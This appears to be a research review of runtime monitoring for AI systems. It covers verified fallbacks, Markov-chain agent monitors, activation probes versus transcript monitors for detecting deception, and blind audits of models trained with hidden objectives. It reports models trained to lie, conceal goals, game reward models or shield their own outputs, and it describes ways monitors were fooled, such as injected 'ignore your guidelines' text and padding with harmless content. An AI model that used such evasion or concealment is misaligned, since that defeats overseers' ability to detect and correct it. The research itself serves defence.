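*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that boxes can also make a proof possible when a network is too large to verify whole. Engineers prove that the later layers behave correctly whenever the values entering them lie inside a box, and the monitor checks during use that they do. Suppose the later layers compute a safety score of 2b − 3a, with a between 0 and 0.04 and b between 0.27 and 0.39. The lowest possible score is 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42, so the score is always positive inside the box. Some monitors reduce false alarms by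 tolerating one or two neurons outside their ranges, but the proof does not cover those cases.

This combination supports part of UMNAI's claim, because the proof and the monitor each cover something the other cannot. However, the network remains opaque. The proof does not show that the earlier layers interpreted the image correctly, and an unfamiliar object can produce values inside the box.

### Handing control to a verified fallback

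Engineers can also keep a system safe without knowing how its main controller works. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, an advanced controller runs the system most of the time while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A small program switches to the simpler controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not keep it safe.

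Suppose an opaque network drives a car at 10 metres per second and can increase its speed by at most 2 metres per second every second. A monitor checks the car every half-second and can hand control to a fallback that slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. Before the next check, the car could travel 5.25 metres and reach 11 metres per second. The fallback would then need another 7.56 metres to stop it. The monitor must therefore take over if an obstacle is within about 12.8 metres. This calculation uses the network's maximum acceleration, but not its weights or its reasons for acting.

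If the assumptions about the car are right, this monitor provably prevents every collision with a stationary obstacle, so its detection rate is 100%. However, it also triggers needless handovers. If a network always braked safely at 9 metres, the monitor would trigger a handover before the network could brake. If the monitor checked every tenth of a second, it could wait until the obstacle was about 7.5 metres away.

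Shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2018, can avoid some needless handovers by judging each action the network proposes. Suppose the car is 12 metres from the obstacle and the network proposes to slow by 4 metres per second every second. By the next half-second check, the car will have travelled 4.5 metres and slowed to 8 metres per second, and the fallback could stop it in another 4 metres. The total is 8.5 metres, so the shield allows the action. It would block a proposal to accelerate. Engineers work out the permitted actions from an explicit model of the environment, so a network can even learn with a shield in place, without taking actions that the model rules out.

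Aviation has used similar arrangements for decades. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a complex new flight controller and a secondary one based on the simpler, well-understood control laws of the 747. NASA, the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin developed a system for the F-16 fighter that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness. Its designers prioritised avoiding interference with the pilot over preventing crashes, because pilots might switch off a system that often intervened needlessly.

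The F-16 system protects an aircraft from the mistakes of a human pilot, whose reasoning no engineer has verified. The two aircraft examples don't involve learned controllers, so they support the general arrangement more than its use with AI. Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to learned components. In the study of Boeing's TaxiNet, a team led by Corina Păsăreanu of NASA's Ames Research Center added runtime guards to the network that estimates the aircraft's position.

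Verified fallback is the strongest challenge to the claim that the acting model must be readable. It still needs explicit parts, which supports UMNAI's use of explicit behavioural models, but these parts can be much simpler than a model that does the whole job. For example, a rule for stopping a car is far easier to write than a rule for driving through a city.

The monitor also needs the car's speed and the obstacle's distance, which may come from an opaque perception network. It needs a safe fallback too. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a software agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state. Engineers also have to define the danger precisely, which is easier for a collision than for deception.

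Comparing a guarded controller with an unguarded one shows what the guard contributes, but not whether a readable controller would be better. To test that, researchers would need to compare a readable controller with an opaque one, using the same guard for both.

### Predicting violations from past runs

Engineers have no equations of motion for a language-model agent, but they can record its behaviour. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) fit a Markov chain to such records and use it to predict whether a run will become unsafe. They originally called the system Pro2Guard.

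An expert first chooses conditions that are either true or false, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Which conditions are true at each moment defines the state, and ProbGuard counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In one household example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, or about 17%.

A program uses these frequencies to calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Suppose an agent has left a lit stove. Each minute it is away, it returns with probability 0.8, stays away safely with probability 0.15 and causes a hazard with probability 0.05. The chance of a hazard before it returns is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.8), or about 6%. ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a chosen threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

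#### Results in driving and household tasks

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios before it happened. It raised no false alarms on safe runs at a threshold of 0.3, but the false-positive rate rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at the threshold that flagged every safe run. At a threshold of 0.3, warnings ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to run, so the shortest warning is too short to be useful. The safe runs also came from only six scenarios. Gao calculates that certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. If each scenario counts as one independent case, six scenarios without an alarm are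 consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

The baseline was REDriver, which measures how close the car's speed, distance and other values are to breaking a rule. At its two looser settings, it gave no advance warning in three of the seven scenarios. At its strictest setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard's 0.3 setting in three scenarios and at the same time in two. Wang and colleagues don't report REDriver's false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor is better at the same false-alarm rate.

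They also tested ProbGuard on a household agent that used the language model GPT-4o-mini. Here they measured the share of runs that became unsafe and the share that completed the task:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
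| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs, but it also reduced completed tasks by more than 80%. Warning the agent balanced safety and task completion better. At a threshold of 0.3, which produced no false alarms in driving, stopping the agent reduced unsafe runs by 28% and completed tasks by 18%. A threshold chosen for one task may therefore work poorly in another.

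These results do not include detection or false-positive rates. Wang and colleagues found that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec, which checks actions against hand-written rules, but they did not report the two systems' unsafe rates side by side. The experiment tests a behavioural model alone, because ProbGuard does not examine the language model's activations and the researchers did not add a monitor that does.

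#### Rare states and poor abstractions

A Markov chain can be badly wrong about states that seldom appear in its training records. If the agent has visited a state four times and always moved somewhere safe, the raw frequencies give a zero chance of danger. ProbGuard normally avoids such zeros by adding one imaginary transition to every valid next state. If there are three valid next states, one of them unsafe, the estimated chance of danger becomes 1/7, or 14%. After 400 safe visits, it would be 1/403, or about 0.25%. With only a few visits, the estimate depends mainly on the imaginary transitions.

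Wang and colleagues fitted each chain to 30 runs. They calculate that their strongest guarantee would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks, and even then the estimated risk would only be within ten percentage points of the true risk, with 95% confidence. In driving, the car stayed in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and some transitions had probabilities below one in 100,000. The strongest guarantee was impractical there, so the researchers used raw frequencies, for which a weaker guarantee needs 185 to 1,016 runs.

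More data cannot fix a poor choice of states. In the researchers' stove example, an agent must not leave a lit stove for more than ten minutes. The conditions record whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. An agent that left one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, so the chain gives them the same risk. Engineers could add a state for each minute, but the 30 runs would then provide fewer observations of each state. ProbGuard does include a countdown for traffic rules with deadlines.

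Each extra true-or-false condition can double the number of states. But if an expert omits an important condition, states that look identical may lead to different outcomes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover such errors.

#### Newer behavioural models

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) handles uncertain estimates with robust Markov models, which allow a range of probabilities for each transition. For example, 30 safe visits to a state are consistent with a danger of up to about 10% per visit, and a cautious monitor can assume the upper end of that range. In the paper's experiments, the learned monitors were more accurate and cautious than the alternatives, especially those without an explicit model. These results support behavioural models more directly than ProbGuard does, but they do not test whether the monitored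 system should be readable.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes testing whether a Markov chain fits an agent's records before using it to estimate reliability. This test could reveal the problem in the stove example if agents that had been away longer were more likely to cause a hazard.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds state machines from the records of language-model agents, including SWE-agent, which repairs software. These agents use 6 to 42 kinds of action, so the machines stay small. A monitor then measures how surprising a run is under the learned machine. An action with probability 1/2 adds one bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/16 adds four. The monitor could flag failing SWE-agent runs before they ended.

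This extends behavioural monitoring to software agents, but failing to repair a program is different from doing something unsafe. The simplest version of the machine also tracks only the most recent action, so an agent stuck in a loop of two common actions would not look surprising by this measure alone.

### Logical rules over internal signals

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to pairing readable internals with explicit rules in a language model. It detects 23 concepts in the model's activations, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxation, and combines them using logical rules. For example, the rule for a scammer posing as a tax authority requires both "threaten" and "taxation".

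To build a detector for threats, the researchers collect a few hundred threatening sentences. They ask the monitored model to think about making threats while revising each sentence, and record its activations as it writes. They then train a small neural network to recognise all 23 concepts from such recordings. During monitoring, the network estimates the probability of each concept for each new piece of text. GAVEL usually keeps a record of every concept detected so far in the conversation, and raises an alarm when the combination satisfies a rule.

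An operator can see which concepts triggered the alarm and change a rule without retraining the detector. An engineer can also prove simple facts about the rules, for example that the tax rule fires only if the detector has found taxation. But the activations are no more readable than before, and nobody has proved that the detector recognises taxation correctly. The rules also ignore order, so the tax rule could fire if a user asks for a pirate story containing threats and later asks about a tax return.

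#### Comparisons with each part alone

GAVEL's experiments compare the pair with each of its parts. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate conversations in nine categories of misuse, from phishing to romance scams, and tested the monitors on a small model called Mistral-7B. Each category had 100 test conversations with misuse and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. To test activations without rules, they trained a classifier to recognise whole categories of misuse. To test rules without activations, they gave the rule definitions to GPT-4, which read only the text. The averages across the nine categories were:

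| Monitor | Misuse detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL: activations and rules | 94% | 1% |
| Activations without rules | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-4 reading text, with rules | 94% | 6% |
| GPT-4 reading text, without rules | 92% | 0.1% |

The activation classifier's figures come from a separate run. Much of the difference between it and GAVEL came from phishing, where the classifier flagged 35% of harmless conversations and GAVEL flagged none. The two were also trained on different data, so GAVEL's rules may not explain the whole improvement.

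The rules raised GPT-4's detection rate by only two percentage points and caused far more false alarms, especially in conversations about elections, where GPT-4 flagged 30% of harmless cases. GAVEL flagged just 1% of the same cases. The election rule requires only that the model create content and discuss electoral politics, which is true of many legitimate articles, so GAVEL's detectors may recognise something narrower than their concept names suggest. If so, a person reading the rule would misunderstand what it detects.

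GAVEL was less precise on ordinary conversations. It flagged 8.8% of general chats from the UltraChat collection and 0.8% of conversations from a collection of everyday dialogues, while the activation classifier without rules flagged 3% and 0%. GAVEL's false-alarm rate also varied between experiments. For online shopping scams, it was 0% in the main comparison, 4% in the test against GPT-4 and 14% in a test of which internal signals to use. An operator would need to set the thresholds on real traffic before relying on any of these figures.

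#### Disguised misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried to hide the misuse from the monitors. When they surrounded it with unrelated harmless text, GPT-4's average detection rate fell to 23%, while GAVEL's remained at 94%. When they inserted instructions telling the monitor to ignore its guidelines, GPT-4's rate was 56% and GAVEL's was again 94%. GAVEL does not follow instructions in the text, so this attack was unlikely to affect it.

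The difference was smaller when the researchers told the conversation-writing model to avoid detection. GAVEL caught 95% of the misuse and GPT-4 caught 84%. For tax scams, GPT-4 did better, catching 91% to GAVEL's 71%. GPT-4 is also much weaker than the models available in late 2026, which may be harder to distract.

The attacks targeted monitors that read text, and the researchers left attacks on GAVEL's own concepts to future work. An attacker might, for example, be able to pressure a victim without activating the "threaten" detector. The researchers also did not combine GAVEL with GPT-4, so their experiments do not measure how much misuse the two would catch together.

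## Controlled comparisons of activation monitors and transcript monitors

Researchers can test whether a language model's activations reveal anything that its transcript does not by giving an activation monitor and a transcript monitor the same cases. In an early comparison, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's activations while it followed instructions to be honest or deceptive about simple facts. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 on their test sets. GPT-4o, which read only the transcripts, did about as well, so the text also contained a strong signal of deception.

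A later correction lowered the probe's detection rate on one dataset but did not affect its AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code did not match the published method. The method averages the token scores in each response and sets the threshold from those averages. The code pooled the individual token scores from all the harmless responses and set the threshold from those. With the published method, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

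*AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by tool-using agents, shows that a small change in threshold can sharply reduce the share of deceptive runs a probe catches. Its probe for false statements reached an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The deceptive agent was a Gemini model, but the researchers replayed its transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and applied the probe to GLM's activations. GLM had not deceived anyone, so the signal must have come from its processing of Gemini's text. A successful activation monitor may therefore be doing no more than extracting information from the transcript efficiently.

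### Deception in new settings

A probe may learn the peculiarities of its training examples instead of what lies have in common. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles largely solved this, with average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on unseen styles, but the probes still failed to transfer between subject areas. Kumar also found no single direction in the activations that represented deception, since probes restricted to one direction had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80.

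Linear probes can do worse than chance on unfamiliar data. After running a lie-detection contest, EleutherAI reported that each of the five linear probes it tested tended to score honest responses higher than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes often failed when statements changed from affirmative to negated, for example from "The sky is green" to "The sky is not blue".

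One response is to use several specialised probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108. But the researchers chose those probes with hindsight, and an operator would not know in advance which type of deception to expect.

Transcript monitors can have the same weakness. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled responses from models under 12 kinds of pressure to lie. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether they had lied in it. This raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but on other types AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Training on one form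 of feigned inability helped detect another, deliberately bad chess play, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. Narrow training data can thus limit any detector, but a large language model starts with broad knowledge that a small probe lacks.

Cooney and colleagues examined a harder change, from lies requested in a prompt to lies instilled by training. They built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. One assumed that the user was female and chose French word endings accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 0.5.

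The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median score fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. The score of a new probe, which read the model's activations as it answered the question "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the decline occurred because thresholds set on ordinary chat no longer separated lies from honest answers. Both probes still usually ranked trained lies above honest answers, with AUROCs of 0.75. The researchers concluded that current detectors could contribute to a wider audit but could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

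### Original runs and replays

If a monitor can get a great deal of information from the activations of a model rereading another model's transcript, the activations from the original run may have no special value. Oldfield and colleagues tested this with two tasks in which the transcript does not determine the answer.

In the first, a model reads a forum post and judges whether its author behaved wrongly. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the model replies with a single letter and no written reasoning. The researchers also ask the model without the hint. They keep the cases in which the hinted answer agrees with the hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the hint changed the answer. Suppose the model blames one post's author with or without the hint, and another's only with it. Both transcripts show a hint and an answer that agrees with it, but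 only the second answer is sycophantic.

In the second task, an agent reviews a proposed code change. The file it retrieves contains a planted note claiming that a human has already approved the change. When the agent accepts the change, the monitor has to determine whether the agent would have rejected it without the note.

The monitor is a small set of extra weights added to the model being monitored. They are active only after the run has ended, when they process the model's stored internal state and output yes or no. The researchers first checked that the monitor could detect something absent from the text. They pushed the model's activations in a random direction or its opposite, and the monitor learned to tell which direction had been used.

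They then trained separate monitors on altered replays of the same conversations. One replay paraphrased the input. Another placed the whole conversation, word for word, inside a single user message. A third left the conversation intact but added a system prompt saying that it was a replay. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run. For comparison, the researchers also used the answer margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers, and simply asked the untrained model. The average AUROCs over five training runs were:

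| Monitor's input | Sycophancy, four models | Code review, Qwen3-14B | Code review, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96–0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Replay with added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Replay in a single message | 0.95–0.97 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrased replay | 0.87–0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Answer margin only | 0.92–0.96 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Untrained self-report | 0.64–0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

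The original run beat all three replays in every setting, but its lead over the best replay was never more than 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B on the sycophancy task, the lead was about 0.004, and its confidence interval included zero. The code-review results cover two models because the larger ones almost always accepted the changes or almost always rejected them, which left too few examples of the other decision.

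The answer margin did well on sycophancy, although it is a single number. A model that only narrowly prefers the hinted answer probably needed the hint to reach it. Calculating the margin requires only the model's output probabilities, not its activations. On code review, the margin was almost useless for Qwen3-14B. For Gemma, it scored slightly higher than the full monitor, but the difference may be due to chance.

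The original activations were more useful when paraphrasing a post changed the answer the model gave without the hint, and with it the correct label. Qwen3-14B had about 170 such cases among its 985 test examples. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but the one trained on the original run had the highest average AUROC for every model, often with a comparatively large lead. The answer margin's AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest. The original run may matter more here because a paraphrase preserves a post's meaning but not the exact wording that tipped the model towards its answer, though Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know the reason.

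They also trained Qwen3-14B monitors to predict the effect of a hint before the model had seen it. The monitor read a run without the hint and was then told what the hint would have said. Access to the original run helped here too, so its benefit does not depend on seeing the model follow the hint.

The monitors trained on replays also read activations, which the same model produced from the same or similar words, so these results do not compare activations with text. They show that the original run adds a little to what a replay provides. A monitor that read only the text, without using the model, might do much worse than both kinds of monitor, or about as well. Oldfield and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that included text-only baselines. Karvonen and colleagues found that access to activations did not improve predictions of a model's behaviour, and Li and colleagues found that text alone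 could do just as well on tests of factual recall.

### Signals that people cannot read

Denamganaï compared activations with transcripts as sources for monitoring, using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. The experiments tested whether a monitor could use these descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. They covered 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B.

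For each conversation, a language model wrote a short, true account and then created plausible alternatives by changing one or two claims, such as whether the user was asking about trademarks or copyright. Monitors ranked each set of accounts using the transcript, the activation or the English explanation.

A monitor can sometimes pick the true account without any evidence, for example because the edits made the false accounts sound odd. Denamganaï therefore tested each monitor with shuffled evidence, taken from the wrong conversation, and used the resulting score as a floor. The gain is the increase over the floor when the monitor has the right evidence, divided by the gap between the floor and a perfect ranking. If a monitor scores 0.6 with shuffled evidence and 0.7 with the right evidence, where 1 is perfect, its gain is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

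A language model that judged the accounts from the transcript gained 92 to 100%, but the same model gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it judged them from the explanations. Monitors using the explanations, or the activations themselves, could often identify which conversation an account described, with gains of 58 to 74% for Qwen. The explanations captured the general subject but lost the details that separate a true account from a similar false one. The training method rewards an explanation for helping to reconstruct an activation, not for preserving those details.

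Denamganaï tested whether the autoencoder's two models had developed a private code. For Qwen, a reconstructing model that had never trained with the explaining model could use its explanations at least as well as the usual partner could, so a private code did not explain why the judge scored lower with the explanations than with the transcript. For both Qwen and Gemma, other ways of turning activations into text also left the judge far below its transcript score. The judge gained 19% with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and at most 7% with the logit lens, which lists the words an activation most strongly suggests.

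The lineups could not have shown an advantage for activations, because the transcript already contained the answers. Denamganaï's other test, which was whether monitors could detect that a hint had caused a model's answer, avoided this problem. Denamganaï first had to remove a shortcut, since a monitor that knows the correct answer can often guess whether the model needed a hint. A linear probe then found information about the hint's effect in the activations of both models. The models' explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading those explanations recovered little of this information.

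An operator could therefore use the probe to flag answers that depended on a hint, but a reviewer could not learn from the available explanations why the probe had flagged them.

Readable descriptions may still help people build better probes. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into separate directions. For each direction, a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values and judged whether the direction reflected a general form of deception. Probes restricted to the most promising directions transferred better, closing 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and an ideal one on reports of insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. The directions that failed to transfer seemed to reflect superficial features of the training examples.

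### FAR.AI's case for white-box tools

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) argues that transcript monitors have structural flaws, including that a language model powerful enough to judge an advanced system may itself be untrustworthy. To illustrate this, the team trained a model that judged the safety of transcripts accurately, except that it always declared its own assistance with biological weapons safe, even though nobody had told it which transcripts were its own.

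A weaker judge may be trustworthy but easy to fool. Another of the team's models solved a programming problem by writing in the expected answer to its single test case, then gave a dubious justification. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the solution even though the researchers had warned it about this trick. A linear probe has no goals of its own, so it can't collude, and no argument can persuade it.

The team's third argument is that a model's outputs may show no trace of a secret goal. The team gives the example of a model that always used the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions but denied having any such goal unless the questioner gave a password. This example supports only the narrower conclusion that a judge could learn nothing from the denial, because a judge who compared several physics answers could notice the word.

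FAR.AI's team acknowledges that a linear probe can miss information that the activations hold in a more complex form, and that probes may generalise less well than language models, which can apply broad knowledge to new cases. A model might also learn to hide its deception from probes. The team thinks this is harder to learn through ordinary reinforcement learning than deceiving a transcript monitor, because suppressing existing internal representations tends to damage a model's abilities. The team recommends using both kinds of monitor.

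#### Probes that watch agents

FAR.AI researchers later tested their case on a large scale in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last response contradicted something it had good reason to believe. Some of these probes read many tokens and layers at once instead of a single point in the network.

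The researchers then used the probes to monitor agents in two simulated workplaces, where some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden task alongside their official one. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in the two settings, and the best transcript monitors reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where a probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than the language model Kimi K3 did.

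Several features of the comparison favoured the probes. The transcript monitors could not read the agents' reasoning or system prompts. An agent's activations can reflect all the text it has received, including instructions to carry out a hidden task, so part of the probes' advantage may have come from text that the researchers withheld from the transcript monitors. The researchers also set each threshold using the test cases, whereas an operator would have to set it in advance. Some of the strongest commercial models did poorly as monitors because their providers' filters blocked many of the requests.

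#### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases in which a lie and an honest answer look the same. Two model organisms denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A judge that read only a denial could not do this, because the text would give no evidence of which model was lying.

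The probes also had to distinguish false denials from honest ones in eight model organisms, each of which falsely denied its own goal and honestly denied other goals. AUROC exceeded 0.90 for five of the models. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had performed poorly on such models four months earlier. More varied training data and more flexible probes seem to have made up much of that shortfall.

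However, a much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this self-report and 0.908 for the probe that read many layers and tokens. Even when a model's printed answer is a lie, its probabilities can show how likely it was to admit lying. An auditor can use this method without access to activations if the developer discloses output probabilities. These experiments therefore show that a transcript can be insufficient, but not that the missing information is available only from a model's internals.

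The probes also missed some hidden goals. The researchers trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona may not believe it has the goal. A probe can detect a belief only in a context where the model holds it, so an auditor who never triggers the dangerous persona may miss the goal.

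Another test covered 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the correct labels by reading the answers as text, so a judge without the models' political bias could detect these falsehoods from the transcript. The probes would be useful to someone whose only available judges shared that bias.

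### Confounds in comparing monitors

Whether a transcript monitor outperforms an activation monitor can depend on whether it has written reasoning to read. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro judge each model's answers together with any reasoning it had written. On prompted lies, this judge had higher balanced accuracy than the Goldowsky-Dill probe on 28 of 32 models. On the other four, Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, the judge scored 0.52 to 0.60 and the probe 0.74 to 0.84. None of these four models writes out its reasoning before answering. The lies were wrong answers to trivia questions, which are hard to tell from honest mistakes without the reasoning.

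The judge also did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82, but the test favoured it. The researchers needed evidence that the model was lying, so they kept only cases in which its reasoning revealed its hidden belief. This problem is hard to avoid because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it said is itself a form of lie detection.

A detector can also succeed by recognising something other than deception. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on numerical summaries of text to detect deliberate underperformance. The classifiers caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise each model's way of writing. The researchers also found that judges tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious. An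 activation monitor could make either mistake, so a fair test needs honest and deceptive answers from the same model, including some honest answers that are wrong.

Incorrect labels can distort the results for both kinds of monitor. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck their examples against the full record, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the changes involved sycophancy, where a model may change its answer at random and happen to agree with the user. Cooney and colleagues checked another dataset, in which models appeared to give wrong answers to avoid helping with dangerous requests. In 34% of the cases labelled as lies, their automated reviewer disagreed with the answer the dataset listed as correct. A detector that treated the models' answers in those cases as honest could have been right but scored as wrong.

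The choice of lies also affects which type of monitor does better. EleutherAI noted that many lies in its contest were false factual claims, which a judge can check without understanding the model's aims. Such tests favour transcript monitors. Tests built from identical denials favour activation monitors, because the text contains no clues. Neither kind of test shows how often real deception would leave evidence in the transcript.

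How much an activation monitor and a transcript monitor add to each other depends on whether they miss the same cases, so even a fair contest between them would not show it. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) propose measuring probes by how much they improve monitoring. They tested eight monitoring methods, comparing the Goldowsky-Dill probes with a capable transcript monitor.

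To measure that improvement, researchers need to score the probe alone, the transcript monitor alone and the pair on the same cases, with the same total number of false alarms. Otherwise, the pair could catch more lies just by raising more alarms. In their main comparisons, Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues score each monitor separately, so their results do not show how many lies both monitors would miss.

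## Blind audits of language models with planted behaviours

Researchers built the monitors in the controlled comparisons to detect something specific, such as lies or the influence of a hint. But someone examining a new model may not know what is wrong with it. In a blind audit, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a language model, and a second team, which is not told what the behaviour is, tries to find it with a given set of tools. The first team knows what it planted, so it can check the second team's answers.

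These audits imitate the examination a developer might carry out before releasing a model. The auditors can send any input, repeat conversations and spend hours on one suspicion before describing what the model does, whereas a monitor in use has to judge each real conversation as it happens. An auditor might establish that a model favours Russia in policy discussions but be unable to tell which of its answers to users are slanted. Every model in the audits is also an opaque language model, so they test white-box access rather than white-box models.

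### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to act on those biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model, and three found its objective, in part by examining features that sparse autoencoders extracted from its activations.

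The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The fourth team's failure shows that the objective was hard to find by querying alone, but not that reading activations was necessary, because the other teams could search the training data for the documents about reward models.

Marks and colleagues also found black-box methods that sometimes exposed the objective. When they had the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a description of the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. Even at the lower rate, an auditor who drew 200 independent samples would have a 91% chance of getting at least one revealing sample.

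For *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B with a somewhat different training procedure. Both methods' success rates fell to nearly zero once the model had learned to conceal the objective. The researchers did find an internal feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending a film. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. The researchers did not know whether this feature would have led an auditing team to the objective.

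### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them run thousands of audits on 56 models.

Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, needed a particular context. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it.

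According to Sheshadri and colleagues, when asked, models trained on conversations disclosed their planted behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents did so on about 51%. The researchers therefore trained the models to conceal the behaviour. The milder method used only examples of replies that did not disclose it, and the stricter one also penalised disclosures. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

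The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named ten possible behaviours, and another model checked whether any of them matched the planted one. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and set of tools. Its average success rates included:

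| Tools | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
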